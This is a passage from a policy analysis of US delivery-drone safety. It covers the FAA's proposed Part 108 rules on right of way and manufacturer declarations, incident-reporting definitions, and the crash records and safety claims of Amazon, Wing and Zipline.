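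Aviation Week's *Viewpoint*, an opinion piece that predates the proposal, makes this case and adds that existing rules already bar much crewed flight below 500 feet. The premise is that few crewed aircraft fly where drones do, so the new duty would rarely matter. That is probably true over most suburbs, but a company could test it by using a ground radar to count crewed aircraft at drone altitudes for a few months.

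The companies' case also depends on pilots being able to see drones, and this part is much harder to defend. FAA guidance has long allowed about 12.5 seconds for a pilot to spot another aircraft, recognise the danger and move out of the way. To have that much time at the closing speed in the earlier example, a pilot would have to spot the drone from about 3,300 feet away. At that distance, a drone 5 feet across looks as big as a millimetre does at arm's length. A pilot could pick it out against a clear sky by looking straight at it, but would have little chance of noticing it among rooftops.

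If neither the drone nor the crewed aircraft can detect the other, the right-of-way rule only determines who was to blame for a collision. The FAA seems to have recognised part of this problem. An advisory committee that included Amazon and Wing proposed a similar rule in 2022, and the agency told GAO that the committee had not accounted for low-flying aircraft without ADS-B or for police flights with ADS-B switched off. The FAA's own proposal has exceptions for busy places, but it would still require those aircraft to give way everywhere else.

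### The pilots' objections

Flying's *Pilots Express Concerns With Part 108 Drone Proposal* reports strong opposition from pilots' groups, including the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) and AOPA, which represents private pilots. The groups agree that the proposal is dangerous, but they argue from different premises.

AOPA argues that everyone in the air shares the duty to see and avoid others, and that right of way should depend on how easily an aircraft can manoeuvre. A balloon can hardly steer, so expecting it to dodge a drone makes little sense. Hang glider pilots similarly told the FAA in 2022 that drones are hard to see, and faster and more agile than hang gliders. AOPA criticised the FAA for changing the rules because it was "too difficult or expensive" for drone operators to equip themselves. Here AOPA assumes that drones can carry adequate sensors at a reasonable cost. Amazon's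 cameras are some evidence that they can, although a regulator would need the risk ratio to know how good the cameras are.

Crop-dusting pilots object that they have little attention to spare for drones. According to NAAA's *Comments on the Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025), the association represents 1,560 businesses that fly crewed aircraft. Their pilots work a few feet above fields while watching for wires, and close to the power lines and railway tracks that the FAA would treat as shielded. In a joint letter with other groups, AOPA (2025) said that many crewed aircraft fly safely below 400 feet, some within 50 feet of infrastructure. The groups asked the FAA to give crewed aircraft the right of way everywhere, including in shielded areas.

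This objection is very persuasive for farmland but matters less for parcel delivery, because few crop dusters fly over the suburbs where Amazon delivers. Helicopters are the bigger concern there. *Part 108*, by the helicopter association VAI, says the proposal "overlooks the operational reality of the 400 feet and below ecosystem".

The change in right of way matters less to airline pilots, because their aircraft broadcast their positions and drones near busy airports would have to give way to them in any case. ALPA's concern depends on whether detect-and-avoid systems are good enough for the controlled airspace that Part 108 would open to drones. A drone that failed to detect an airliner could kill far more people than one that hit a glider, so it is reasonable to ask for a lower risk ratio in that airspace, even though encounters should be rarer.

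The FAA could resolve much of this by requiring drones to detect all aircraft wherever a meaningful number of local aircraft don't broadcast their position, which is close to what CSIS recommends. The *A54 Final Report* (2021), an ASSURE study, proposes another option, airspace that aircraft without ADS-B could reserve and drones would stay out of. This could work for crop dusters who know which fields they will spray the next day, but not for air ambulance pilots, who can't know in advance where accidents will happen.

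### The reopened comment period

The FAA received about 3,100 comments on its proposal, and more than half discussed right of way. Many commenters said that a rule that changes from place to place would confuse pilots. Others called the detection requirement for busy areas too expensive and unproven. On 28 January 2026, the FAA reopened comments for 14 days on right of way and "electronic conspicuity" (devices that make an aircraft detectable electronically). AVweb's *FAA Declines Extension for Part 108 Comment Period* reports that the agency refused to extend this period, saying the public had already had 60 days to comment on the issues.

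The FAA asked seven questions, all about equipment for crewed aircraft. It wanted to know which alternatives to ADS-B Out exist, how soon they could be on sale, what standard they should meet and whether they can keep a pilot anonymous. It did not ask how well drones can detect aircraft that aren't broadcasting, or what that would cost. It had earlier considered requiring ADS-B Out for all crewed flight below 500 feet, but dropped the idea because of the cost to pilots. The questions suggest it was looking for a cheaper way to get the same result.

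Ambrose reports in *Rulemaking Watch* that Amazon favours detect and avoid on all Part 108 drones, while Wing opposes a requirement to detect aircraft that don't broadcast. Each position suits the company's own aircraft, since Amazon has already paid for cameras and Wing's drones are light. Amazon's support weakens the claim that such a requirement is impractical, at least for larger drones.

A cheap portable beacon would help everyone, and even critics of the proposal want one. AOPA's *Aviators seek revisions to proposed drone rule* reports that a coalition of pilots' groups asked the FAA to approve such devices quickly and consider paying for them. The FAA wrote a standard for a simplified beacon years ago, but no manufacturer had built one when GAO asked, partly because of development costs. Government tests of portable devices in 2024 found that the signal can weaken depending on where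 in the cockpit the pilot mounts the device, which way it points and how the aircraft is built. Some pilots also don't want to be tracked.

The FAA's sixth question is about an indicator that warns the pilot when the beacon stops working. Without one, a pilot whose beacon failed would lose the right of way under the proposal without knowing it, and the drone would at the same moment lose its only means of detecting the aircraft. The FAA should require the indicator, and because some pilots will miss the warning, drones should also carry a second means of detecting aircraft.

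### What GAO found missing from the FAA's plans

GAO published its report on 4 February 2026, while the comment period was still open. The FAA eventually wants all aircraft, including drones, to share their positions electronically, and aims to have the first parts of this system working by about 2035. Because drones can't transmit ADS-B, the system needs a new technology that lets drones and crewed aircraft communicate with each other.

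GAO found that the FAA had not specified who would develop detect and avoid technology for drones or which technical milestones they would have to meet. One of the FAA's planning documents shows detect and avoid as an activity running from 2024 to 2030, but lists only four milestones, all in 2025 and 2026. FAA officials said that they had few resources and had put them into the Part 108 rule and individual approvals. GAO's one recommendation was that the FAA set out clear roles, estimated costs and technical milestones, and the Department of Transportation agreed. Congress separately requires the FAA to produce an integrated plan for the future airspace by May 2027.

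GAO's evidence on the sensors is weaker because it comes mainly from interviews with about two dozen organisations that GAO did not choose as a representative sample. The report also covers only drones under 55 pounds, which excludes the MK30. Neither limitation affects the finding about planning, which is based on FAA documents.

Amazon's 2030 delivery target falls five years before the first parts of the shared system are due. Until those parts are in place, the only ways to prevent a collision with an aircraft that isn't broadcasting are to detect it, keep drones out of its way, or persuade its pilot to carry a beacon. The FAA controls all three through its exemptions and the final rule, and it can require the first two without waiting for new technology.

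## Comparing the records of Amazon, Wing and Zipline

Between October 2025 and November 2026, eight Amazon drones, two Zipline drones and one Wing drone hit something or made an unplanned landing away from base while delivering in the United States, according to public reports. Nobody outside the companies can know whether Wing is the safest of the three, because the counts depend on which events companies must report, who notices the others, and how many flights each company made.

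### What legally counts as an accident

According to eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft*, a drone flight counts as an accident if somebody dies or is seriously injured, or if the drone "holds an airworthiness certificate and sustains substantial damage". Serious injuries include most broken bones, damage to an internal organ, and anything that requires more than 48 hours in hospital. A broken finger or a cut that needs a few stitches usually doesn't qualify.

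The condition about certificates excludes most delivery crashes, because the companies have exemptions that let their drones fly without one. If an MK30 fell into a street and burned completely, the crash would not legally count as an accident unless someone was badly hurt.

This is odd, because the NTSB rewrote the definition in 2022 with delivery drones in mind. Until then, damage to a drone counted as an accident only if the drone weighed at least 300 pounds. NTSB's *Amendment to the Definition of Unmanned Aircraft Accident* (2022) explains that lighter drones had begun flying out of sight over populated areas, and that investigating a damaged delivery drone could reveal significant safety problems. The agency first proposed including drones with an airworthiness "approval" as well as those with a certificate. The Small UAV Coalition asked it to confirm that "approval" covered exemptions.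 The NTSB instead deleted the word because it expected certificates to become more common, but four years later the three main delivery companies still rely on exemptions.

Some test crashes are better documented than crashes over homes. The NTSB published a final report on the MK30 that hit a cart at Amazon's test range in February 2025, but it declined to investigate the MK30 that cut an internet cable in Waco. The test drone probably held an experimental certificate, which would explain the difference. The NTSB kept experimental aircraft in its definition of an accident because investigating them can expose a fault before it affects the public.

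The definition also puts companies with certified drones at a slight disadvantage, because they must report every substantially damaged aircraft, while companies flying under an exemption need not.

### Other ways to learn of a crash

Operators must also notify the NTSB immediately of certain serious incidents, whether or not the drone has a certificate. These include a flight control failure, a fire in flight, the loss of part of a propeller in the air, and more than $25,000 of damage to other people's property. The drone in Huntington Woods lost a propeller to a cable, so Amazon presumably had to notify the agency. But the notification is not a public report, and the operator must file a written report on an incident only if the NTSB asks for one.

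The FAA sometimes confirms an event in a preliminary notice. After two MK30s hit a crane in Tolleson, Gizmodo cited a notice that described the damage as "substantial". Such notices can appear within days, long before anyone has established a cause.

The FAA can also require reporting as a condition of an exemption. It has a form for drone "flight anomalies". The instructions from the Department of Transportation (DOT) list questions about whether a parachute deployed, whether the deployment was unexpected, and whether the flight was under Part 135, the rule for delivery companies. If the companies file this form after every parachute landing, the FAA already has much of the information that the public lacks.

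The $500 damage threshold that the FAA mentioned after the Huntington Woods crash comes from Part 107, the small-drone rule. Drones making paid deliveries beyond the pilot's sight don't fly under that rule, so it is unclear whether the threshold applies to them. The NTSB refused to adopt the threshold in 2022, arguing that the cost of damage is arbitrary and may have nothing to do with safety.

Other events become public only if someone chooses to disclose them. Amazon itself reported the Waco collision, and a passer-by filmed an MK30 that had landed beside a road in Baton Rouge.

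### One company, four totals

The NTSB may investigate any event that threatens air safety, even if it isn't legally an accident. It investigated in Tolleson even though, as Unmanned Airspace noted, the drones there were flying under an exemption. The agency therefore had a choice when it labeled the Waco collision a "non-action event", as FLYING reported, and a tally of NTSB investigations omits that collision.

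The table counts Amazon's drones in customer service from 1 October 2025 to 26 November 2026, using the events in DroneXL's tracker.

| What counts | MK30s |
|---|---|
| Accident under the NTSB's definition | 0 |
| Reported NTSB investigation | 3, or 4 if the agency investigated Richardson |
| Collision with an obstacle | 5 |
| Collision or unplanned landing away from base | 8 |

The three drones that appear only in the last row landed without hitting anything. One made an emergency landing on a pavement in Goodyear, Arizona, on 14 October 2025. Another came down on a grass verge in Baton Rouge around 10 September 2026, upright with all six propellers intact. The third landed on a lawn in Waco later that month. Amazon has not given a cause for the two September landings, and no public information links any of the three to a sensor or a software update.

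All four totals are defensible, but comparing companies requires using the same row for each. Even DroneXL, which tries to apply one rule to every company, includes the test crashes of December 2024 and a package that fell into a swimming pool, although its rule covers neither. Its page on Wing still has a headline figure of zero crashes above a table that lists one.

### Wing and the power lines

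On 29 September 2022, a Wing drone carrying a meal came to rest on an 11,000-volt power line in Logan, near Brisbane. *Wing delivery drone crashes into power lines in Australia* (Wessling, 2022) reports that the drone caught fire and fell. About 2,000 customers lost power for up to 45 minutes, and another 300 for around three hours. Wing called the event a "precautionary controlled landing".

Wing also said that the power cut happened while crews were retrieving the drone and that it was reviewing the event, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Drone crash into powerline “cuts electricity supplies to over 2000 Brisbane residents”* (2022). Even if that is true, the crews had to retrieve the drone from a live power line because it had landed there. Calling the landing "controlled" is generous unless Wing can show that the drone had no better option.

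It is not publicly known why the Wing drone went down. Drone News Africa's *Wing drone goes down Down Under* reports a guess by a spokesman for Energex, the electricity network, that the cause was equipment malfunction or human error. Energex found no permanent damage and did not ask Wing to pay.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau investigates some drone accidents. Its *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting* (2025) covers a Melbourne light display that lost more than 400 of its 500 drones. The bureau does not appear to have published anything on the Logan landing.

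Wing's known US crash happened on 1 March 2026 in Kemah, Texas. According to DroneXL, a drone returning from a Walmart delivery came down near a main road and burned. The fire chief said it might have hit a power line, and the cause was still under review. Wing reported no injuries or property damage. The fire department reported the crash to the NTSB, but no official report appears to be public.

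The low weight of Wing's drones does little to reduce the danger of a battery fire or a power cut. If the Kemah incident also involved a line, the FAA should ask Wing the same questions about wires that it asks Amazon.

Wing's count of two events in three and a half years may be incomplete, though it would be a very good record for a company that has made more than a million deliveries. DroneXL asked Wing for the date and place of every US landing outside its bases since 2019, and Wing did not answer. One of Wing's 14-pound drones in a hedge is also much less likely to make the local news than one of Amazon's 78-pound drones on a garage roof. If the two companies had equal rates of unplanned landings, but 90% of Amazon's became public and only 30% of Wing's did, Amazon's rate would appear three times as high.

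### Zipline's parachute landings

Zipline's P2 has a parachute for problems it cannot solve in the air. When the parachute opens, the propellers stop and the drone sounds an alarm, and a local team goes to collect it. DroneXL lists two such landings, both in Texas:

- On 26 July 2026 in Greenville, a P2 drifted down onto a residential street and stopped about three feet from a parked pickup truck. Nobody was hurt, and Walmart staff took it away under a tarpaulin.
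- On 4 September 2026 in Cypress, a P2 on its way to collect an order landed in the southbound lanes of Highway 6. There were no injuries and no damage. Zipline cited a "midflight issue" and had not determined the cause.

In written answers on 16 September, Zipline gave no cause for either landing. Neither landing appears to have led to an official report or a suspension of service. The company says that its flight-critical systems have no single point of failure. If so, each drone either had several failures at once or opened its parachute as a precaution while it could still fly. A regulator should treat these two cases very differently, because several failures at once would cast doubt on the backups.

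The day after the Cypress landing, a Zipline co-founder described a software update that had changed how the fleet flies and cut 48 seconds from a typical delivery. No public evidence connects the update to either landing. Zipline could settle whether there is a connection by publishing which software version each drone was running.

A parachute slows a falling drone, but the drone then drifts with the wind and cannot steer away from a road. A simple count would not show this trade-off. Amazon's MK30 has no parachute, but in Baton Rouge one selected a verge beside the traffic as its landing site. A P2 on a parachute is much less dangerous to a pedestrian below than a falling MK30, but a drone that can select its landing site might be safer for a driver on Highway 6.

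These two landings provide almost no evidence about Zipline's older P1 fleet in Africa. A fair account of that fleet would require records from aviation authorities in countries such as Rwanda and Ghana, and Zipline's own incident count, which it did not give DroneXL.

### "Without a safety incident"

Zipline's safety claim has changed several times. In April 2026, Zipline (2026) wrote that its drones had flown far enough to cover every American road more than 30 times without a serious injury. In July, *Zipline's 13X growth fuels US expansion, new hires* (2026), a trade news report in Logistics Update Africa, made the broader claim that there had been no "safety incident", though the wording may be the outlet's own. In August, announcing a partnership with Uber, Zipline (2026) wrote only that it had flown "safely". Zipline gave the September versions in statements to a Houston television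 station and to DroneXL.

| Date in 2026 | Miles flown | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April | 130 million | "without a serious injury" |
| July | 135 million | "without a safety incident" |
| 17 August | 135 million | "safely flown" |
| 4 September | 140 million | without a serious injury |
| 16 September | 140 million | "without injury" |

Federal regulations define an incident as an occurrence short of an accident that "affects or could affect the safety of operations". A 55-pound drone in the lanes of a highway meets that definition. A lost drone would too, because the FAA form's glossary, *UAS Flight Anomaly Report Definitions*, gives an overdue aircraft believed to have had an accident as an example of a serious incident.

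A parachute landing is much less likely to count as an accident. In 2022 the NTSB agreed with commenters that damage from features working as designed, such as parachutes, isn't "substantial damage", and that deliberately sacrificing a drone for safety isn't an accident. Zipline could therefore truthfully report no accidents even if it had parachute landings every week, but it couldn't truthfully claim to have had no incidents.

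The July claim predates the Greenville landing, so those two events don't disprove it. But Zipline calls parachute landings "rare", which suggests there have been others, and it would be surprising if its fleet had flown 135 million miles before the first one.

### Comparing drones with cars

Zipline told DroneXL that 140 million miles of driving would produce more than 700 crashes, about 100 injuries and at least one death. If the company's drones have injured nobody, that is far better than driving, and the difference is much too large to be luck. The absence of deaths is much weaker evidence, because a fleet as deadly as driving, at an average of one death per 140 million miles, would still have a 37% chance of killing nobody over that distance.

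The comparison has two other weaknesses. Many people hurt in car crashes are inside the cars, and a drone has nobody on board. Zipline also compares all car crashes, including those that hurt nobody, with drone injuries alone. A fair comparison would set the 700 car crashes against the number of drones that crashed, went missing or came down by parachute, a number Zipline hasn't published.

Most of those miles also come from the older P1. According to FreightWaves' *Zipline drone delivery takes flight in Texas with Walmart*, Zipline had made nearly 1.5 million deliveries when it launched the P2 service in April 2025. It had made more than 2.5 million by July 2026 (Zipline, 2026). Even if the P2 made all of the roughly one million deliveries in between and flew its maximum range of 24 miles for each, it would have flown 24 million miles, about a sixth of the total. But Zipline's average flight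 takes three minutes, which is about 3.5 miles at the P2's cruising speed. At seven miles per round trip, the P2's share would be 5%.

At least five-sixths of the record is therefore good evidence that Zipline can run a large drone service, but weak evidence about the P2.

### The few rates that can be calculated

Calculating a crash rate requires counts of crashes and flights that cover the same aircraft, places and dates. The companies' public totals rarely provide such matching counts.

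| Company | Public total | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | More than 70,000 flights by August 2026 | The period, places and types of flight |
| Wing | More than 1 million deliveries by September 2026 | US share, miles and hours |
| Zipline | More than 2.5 million deliveries and 140 million miles by September 2026 | US share, P2 share and hours |
| Walmart (Wing and Zipline) | More than 1 million deliveries by May 2026 | Split between the two operators |

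The last total comes from Walmart (2026). No company in the table gives flight hours, which a regulator would need to calculate deaths per hour.

Amazon's figure of 70,000 flights can't be the MK30's full total. On 19 August 2026, Amazon reported delivering hundreds of thousands of packages since January, and an MK30 carries one package at a time. Four MK30s had hit something while in customer service by that date. Dividing 70,000 flights by four gives one collision per 17,500 flights, which overstates the collision rate.

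Amazon's delivery figure for January to August can be used to calculate a rough rate, because the known events can be counted over the same months. "Hundreds of thousands" of deliveries means at least 200,000. Only one MK30, the one in Richardson, is publicly known to have hit something or landed away from base in that period, so the rate is at most one known event per 200,000 deliveries.

Walmart counted more than 400,000 deliveries by Wing and Zipline from February to April 2026. The only known event in that period was Wing's crash in Kemah, which gives a combined rate of about one per 400,000 deliveries.

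These figures don't establish that Amazon's rate is twice as high, even though they appear to show it. If both groups had the same true rate and there were two events in total, a split of one each would happen 44% of the time. The comparison also depends on the dates chosen, since extending Amazon's period to the end of September would raise its count from one to three. Both counts include only the events that became public.

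A separate rate for Wing would be even rougher. Sowa's Polish news report *Manna z nieba. Albo burrito. Nowy trend zyskuje na popularności* gave Wing's total as 750,000 deliveries in January 2026. By September the total had passed one million, so Wing made at least 250,000 deliveries in between, with one known crash. But Wing makes thousands of deliveries a day, so the figure of "more than one million" could be well out of date.

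Zipline's claim of no serious injuries also covers the same period as its delivery total, which is its whole history worldwide. With no serious injuries in 2.5 million deliveries, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about one per 830,000 deliveries. Zipline and Uber plan to make one million deliveries a day. At that volume, a rate just below the bound would mean more than one serious injury a day. The true rate is probably far lower, but Zipline's record, the largest in the industry, is still too small to establish that.

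A reliable ranking would need many more events. If two companies made the same number of flights and one crashed twice as often as the other, it would take about 75 crashes between them to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual 95% confidence. Counting unplanned landings, which are more common than crashes, would reveal a difference sooner and with less harm, provided that every company reported all of them.

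Crash rates would still not measure how much harm each crash does. Wing's 14-pound drones might be safer for people below even if they crashed twice as often as Amazon's heavier ones.

### What a pause may mean

Outsiders often can't tell whether a company stopped flying because it noticed a warning early, because it found a fault late, or because a regulator told it to.

Amazon's pause in January 2025 had elements of all three. It came before any drone had crashed on a customer flight, but a month after two test crashes with a possibly related fault. Amazon chose when to stop but needed the FAA's approval to restart.

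Amazon's pause after the Tolleson collisions came only after two drones had burned. Fox Business reported that Amazon planned to resume flights while federal investigators were still examining the collisions. The pause may have been long enough to add checks for cranes, but it was too short for an independent finding on why the second drone took off. The emergency landing in Goodyear came 11 days after flights resumed. Without a known cause for the landing, it is impossible to tell whether a longer pause would have prevented it.

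Neither Wing nor Zipline is publicly known to have stopped flying after any of the four events described above. This could mean that each problem affected only one drone, or that the companies accepted more risk. If two companies found the same sensor fault, the more careful one might stop flying for a week to fix it, while the other kept flying and installed the fix overnight. Only the more careful company would then have a pause on its record.

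Regulators and journalists should therefore not count a pause alone against a company, and a long pause may be a good sign. They can learn more from when the first warning appeared, when flights stopped, what changed, and who approved the restart. A long gap between the warning and the halt in flights is a bad sign.

### How much should companies publish?

Residents have a strong claim to incident data because they bear part of the risk without choosing it. Engineers at other companies could also learn from the data. If Wing had published a cause for the Logan landing in 2022, Amazon might have learned about overhead lines three years before its drone hit one in Waco.

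Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. Zipline told DroneXL that some of the outlet's questions touched on proprietary information. This is plausible for questions about how the drone detects a fault, but much less plausible for the number of parachute landings per 1,000 flights, because a competitor can't use that number to copy the design.

Withholding a company's name can also be pointless. According to DroneXL (2022), an FAA report on the June 2021 crash of an Amazon drone left out the company's name but gave the model as MK27. Anyone who knew the model could identify the company, and another FAA document about an MK27 crash named Amazon.

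The risk of discouraging reports is more serious. Amazon reported its Waco collision and then faced a federal investigation and national headlines. If companies that report incidents get worse publicity than those that don't, some will report less or define incidents more narrowly. The Small UAV Coalition raised a related problem when it commented on the NTSB's 2021 proposal for a new definition of an accident, arguing that counting damage to the drone would discourage companies from building drones that break apart to protect people. The NTSB addressed this objection by excluding damage that happens by design, and a public count could list such damage separately.

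The best compromise is to treat events that anybody could see differently from those that only the company knows about. When a drone comes down on a roof, road or lawn, the crash is already public, so the operator loses little by reporting it, and publication should be compulsory. Companies should also have to report sensor disagreements and near misses to the FAA, but the agency could publish only industry totals for these. It would then learn about problems early without giving companies a reason to hide them.

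In comments on the same 2021 proposal, the Cargo Airline Association warned that a broad definition of accidents could overwhelm the NTSB with minor investigations. That is a good reason not to investigate every damaged drone, but companies could still count them. Each company could publish a short monthly table of its flights, flight hours, collisions, parachute landings, other unplanned landings, missing drones and injuries of any severity. The table should list each aircraft model and country separately and give the dates of major software changes.

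Zipline says it will release a safety document that answers more of DroneXL's questions. The most useful figures it could contain are the number of P2 flights in the United States and how many of them ended in a parachute descent.

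## What the proposed Part 108 would accept as evidence

Part 108 would replace most of the FAA's individual approvals with common requirements. A manufacturer would test its drone against an industry standard and declare that it complies, and an operator would then need a permit or a certificate to fly it out of sight. The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025 and had not issued the final rule by 3 December 2026, so the terms may change. The proposal would give the FAA much better data on drones in service than it has now, but before a drone entered service, the FAA would depend largely on the manufacturer's own tests.

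### Permits and certificates

According to the FAA's fact sheet, the proposal would divide operators by risk. The agency could "promptly" issue permits for services with limits on fleet size, drone weight and scope. A company with larger, heavier or faster drones, or a bigger fleet, would need a certificate, which the FAA would grant only after a thorough review. The company would also need a training programme and a safety management system, a formal process for finding hazards, reducing them and checking that the measures work. Permits would be shorter-term than certificates and have looser reporting requirements, according to News/Media Alliance's *FAA Releases Drone Rulemaking*.

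With its 78-pound drones and nearly 6,000 flights a day, Amazon would almost certainly need a certificate. A hospital with three 14-pound drones might need only a permit. It makes sense to ask more of large services, because expected deaths rise with the number of flights. But fleet size is only a rough measure of how many flights a service makes, since one company's drones may each fly five times a day and another's fifty times.

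Area approvals would give the FAA a better measure. The agency would still make decisions about individual places, because every operator would need approval for the area where it wants to fly. The operator would have to give the area's boundaries, the approximate number of flights a day, and the places where drones take off, land and load. It would also have to show that communications coverage is adequate and explain what happens if the link to a drone fails.

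The FAA would also decide case by case whether one person may oversee several drones at once. Large delivery services depend on this arrangement, so an important part of their approval would still require individual review.

*Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule* (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025) gives the upper weight limit as 1,320 pounds, including the payload. At the MK30's cruising speed, a drone that heavy would have about 200,000 foot-pounds of kinetic energy, some 16 times as much as a loaded MK30 and eight times the limit for the "low-risk" drones that can get a type certificate mainly through flight hours. Perkins Coie's *FAA Proposes New Rule to Normalize Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* describes three weight categories. The tests need to become much harder from one category to the next, because a standard written for a parcel drone would be far too lenient for a 1,320-pound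 aircraft.

### Five population categories

The proposal sorts flights over people into five categories by population density. Operators would face more restrictions and need more safety technology as density rises. The proposal would bar them from flying over large open-air gatherings such as concerts, sporting events or crowded parks.

This partly revives an idea that the FAA dropped for type certificates, and it is open to the same objection, that population density is a poor guide to how many people are outdoors. A school playground at lunchtime may be in a thinly populated category, and it isn't obviously a "large gathering". The categories are still useful for a common rule, since an operator can look them up without waiting for an FAA official to decide. The FAA should treat them as a minimum and use the area approval to ask about places where people gather.

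### Supervisors instead of pilots

An operations supervisor would be responsible for the safety and security of the whole service, including whether the staff are properly trained and the drones stay within their operating limits. Flight coordinators would oversee the drones directly and step in if necessary. Neither role would require an FAA pilot certificate.

The fact sheet lists both posts as requirements for certificate holders, but Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* describes them as required for any approved operator and cites section 108.35 for the supervisor. A supervisor could qualify through training, experience or expertise.

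DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) quotes the FAA's reason for not requiring pilot certificates. The pilot of a crewed aircraft controls the flight from the flight deck, but the FAA expects drones under Part 108 to be so autonomous that pilot certification would not fit the job. This is reasonable, since no coordinator could have acted in time to save the MK30s that shut off their motors in mid-air. But safety then depends more on the software, so the FAA should ask for stronger evidence about it.

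Coordinators would still make some critical decisions. In Tolleson, somebody needed to keep the second drone on the ground after the first one disappeared. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) would check staff for security risks, in some cases with fingerprints and a criminal record search, but these checks wouldn't test whether staff know when to stop launches. The company would have to teach that in its own training.

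### How a drone would gain acceptance

Instead of the usual airworthiness certificate, manufacturers would obtain what FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* calls an "airworthiness acceptance" for their drones, based on standards that industry writes and the FAA approves. The process would have six steps, which also cover the period after the drone enters service.

1. Industry writes a standard. A body such as ASTM, which already publishes a flight-test programme for drones, would set out what a design must do and how to test it. The FAA would examine the standard itself and decide whether to accept it. This is the agency's best opportunity to set a high bar, since it would measure every later step against this document.

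2. The manufacturer tests the drone. It would also set operating limits, for example on wind or temperature. The manufacturer would do this work and keep the compliance information and test data. The FAA's fact sheet does not describe agency staff watching the tests or reviewing every result.

3. The manufacturer declares that the drone complies. AUVSI's *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, an analysis by the drone industry's trade association, compares this with light-sport aircraft, small recreational aeroplanes whose makers declare that they meet industry standards. At this step, the FAA would be taking the manufacturer's word that it ran the tests properly and interpreted them correctly.

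4. The FAA accepts the declaration. How much this adds depends on whether officials only check that the declaration is complete or also examine some of the data behind it.

5. The manufacturer controls changes to the design. It would keep "configuration control documentation", which is a record of the parts and software that make up each version of the drone. A good record would let an inspector find out exactly which software a drone was running when it crashed.

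6. Operators report failures. The FAA would receive these reports directly, while the manufacturer would keep its own data on the drone's safety in service.

The FAA already runs a smaller system of this kind for Remote ID, the identification signal that drones broadcast. According to *AC 89-2*, the FAA's guidance to manufacturers, the agency relies on the producer's declaration that the equipment meets the requirements. The Remote ID rules in the eCFR let the FAA inspect facilities, witness tests and rescind a declaration. If a safety issue remains unresolved, the agency proposes to rescind the declaration and gives the holder 30 days to respond with evidence. A separate provision covers safety emergencies.

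These powers would be a good model for Part 108, but the 30 days would be too long for a fault that makes drones fall. A fleet of Amazon's size would make about 180,000 flights in that time. To stop flights sooner, the FAA would need to use its emergency powers, or the final rule would need to let the agency ground the drones while the manufacturer prepares its answer.

Relying on declarations is also much easier to justify for Remote ID. A manufacturer's mistake about its Remote ID equipment may leave the police unable to identify a drone, which is less serious than a mistake about how the drone measures height, which may cause it to fall on someone.

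### Compared with the present routes

The difference between a type certificate and a manufacturer's declaration is clearest in Remote ID. The FAA checks a drone's Remote ID equipment during type certification. If the drone doesn't go through that process, the manufacturer files a declaration for the equipment instead.

Type certification of small drones uses flight hours as evidence of reliability. The criteria for the Wingcopter, a German delivery drone, took effect in April 2022, according to the Federal Register (2022). They use the same durability and reliability testing as the criteria for Amazon's MK27-2. A Part 108 standard could require the same flights, but a different party would decide whether the drone passed.

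| | Type certificate | Exemption | Part 108 acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges the drone | FAA | FAA | Manufacturer, against a standard the FAA has accepted |
| Main evidence before service | Flight hours without a disqualifying failure, and deliberate failures | The applicant's safety case | Tests in the standard, and a declaration |
| Pass mark | Agreed with each applicant | No fixed figure | The same for everyone using the standard |
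| Main protection if the evidence is weak | Limits on the design's use | Conditions on each operator's flights | Operating limits, area approval and reports from service |

The FAA doesn't publish the number of flight hours it requires for a type certificate. Part 108 could improve on this if an accepted standard included the number. Outsiders could then calculate what failure rate a pass supports, and could argue for more hours before anyone built a drone to meet the standard.

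Europe would require more than Part 108 in the case that matters most for suburban delivery, the medium-sized drone in the earlier example. Under SORA, EASA itself should verify that drone's design, while Part 108 would rely on the manufacturer's declaration. The FAA could narrow this gap by requiring an independent laboratory to witness the tests for heavier drones and more densely populated areas.

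### A new version of the altitude software

A manufacturer could get its drone accepted and then rewrite the software that calculates the drone's height, introducing a fault like the one that brought down two MK30s in December 2024. Rules could protect the public by requiring new tests, a new declaration, notice to the FAA and a halt to flights.

The table compares these with the FAA's fact sheet, a short summary of a proposal that takes up 180 pages in the Federal Register (FAA, 2025). A duty missing from the fact sheet may therefore still be in the proposal.

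| Duty | What the fact sheet includes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New tests | Manufacturers test drones to meet the standard and keep the data | Which changes make the old results invalid |
| New declaration | No mention of design changes | Whether a declaration covers one software version or all later ones |
| Notice to the FAA | Manufacturers keep records of the drone's configuration | Whether they must tell the FAA, and whether before or after release |
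| Halt to flights | Operators report unplanned landings and losses of control | Whether any event stops flights automatically |

New tests are the easiest to justify, because the manufacturer declares that a particular drone meets a standard, and tests run with the old altitude software don't support that claim for the new software. A standard could make this explicit, as ASTM's flight-test programme does. A looser standard might let the manufacturer decide that the change was minor, and the engineers who wrote a harmful change may well have thought it was minor.

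Keeping a record of a software change is a much weaker safeguard than notifying the FAA of it. The manufacturer's files might show exactly when it released new altitude software, but the FAA would have no reason to open them until a drone fell. The FAA's fact sheet lists "software revisions" among the records that data service providers must keep. These providers are companies, or delivery operators themselves, that run the services for keeping drones apart. The FAA would approve and regulate them, and require their services to go through vetting and testing. It would be odd to check the software that keeps drones apart more closely than the software that controls when a drone's motors stop.

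The manufacturer could at least test the new version under a permit, since permits could cover flight testing. Mondaq's *FAA Moves To Activate Section 927 Waiver Authority* suggests that section 927 waivers could also help other companies improve their drones once Part 108 is in force. Either way, testing a change would be lawful and fairly easy, so a manufacturer would have little justification for trying it first on customers.

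The final rule should require a new declaration for any change to software that can stop the motors, alter the height reading or choose a landing place. The declaration should name the software version, and the FAA should receive it before that version is released. Other changes should require only a record.

### What reports from service would reveal

Delivery companies now mostly fly drones they designed themselves. Part 108 would make it easier for one manufacturer to supply many operators, which would change who can notice a fault.

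Suppose 20 small companies fly the drone with the faulty software, each making 100 flights a day, and the fault appears once in 10,000 flights. Each company would have a failure every 100 days on average and might put it down to bad luck, but the 20 companies together would have one every five days. The second failure would probably happen to a different company from the first, so only the manufacturer or the FAA could connect them.

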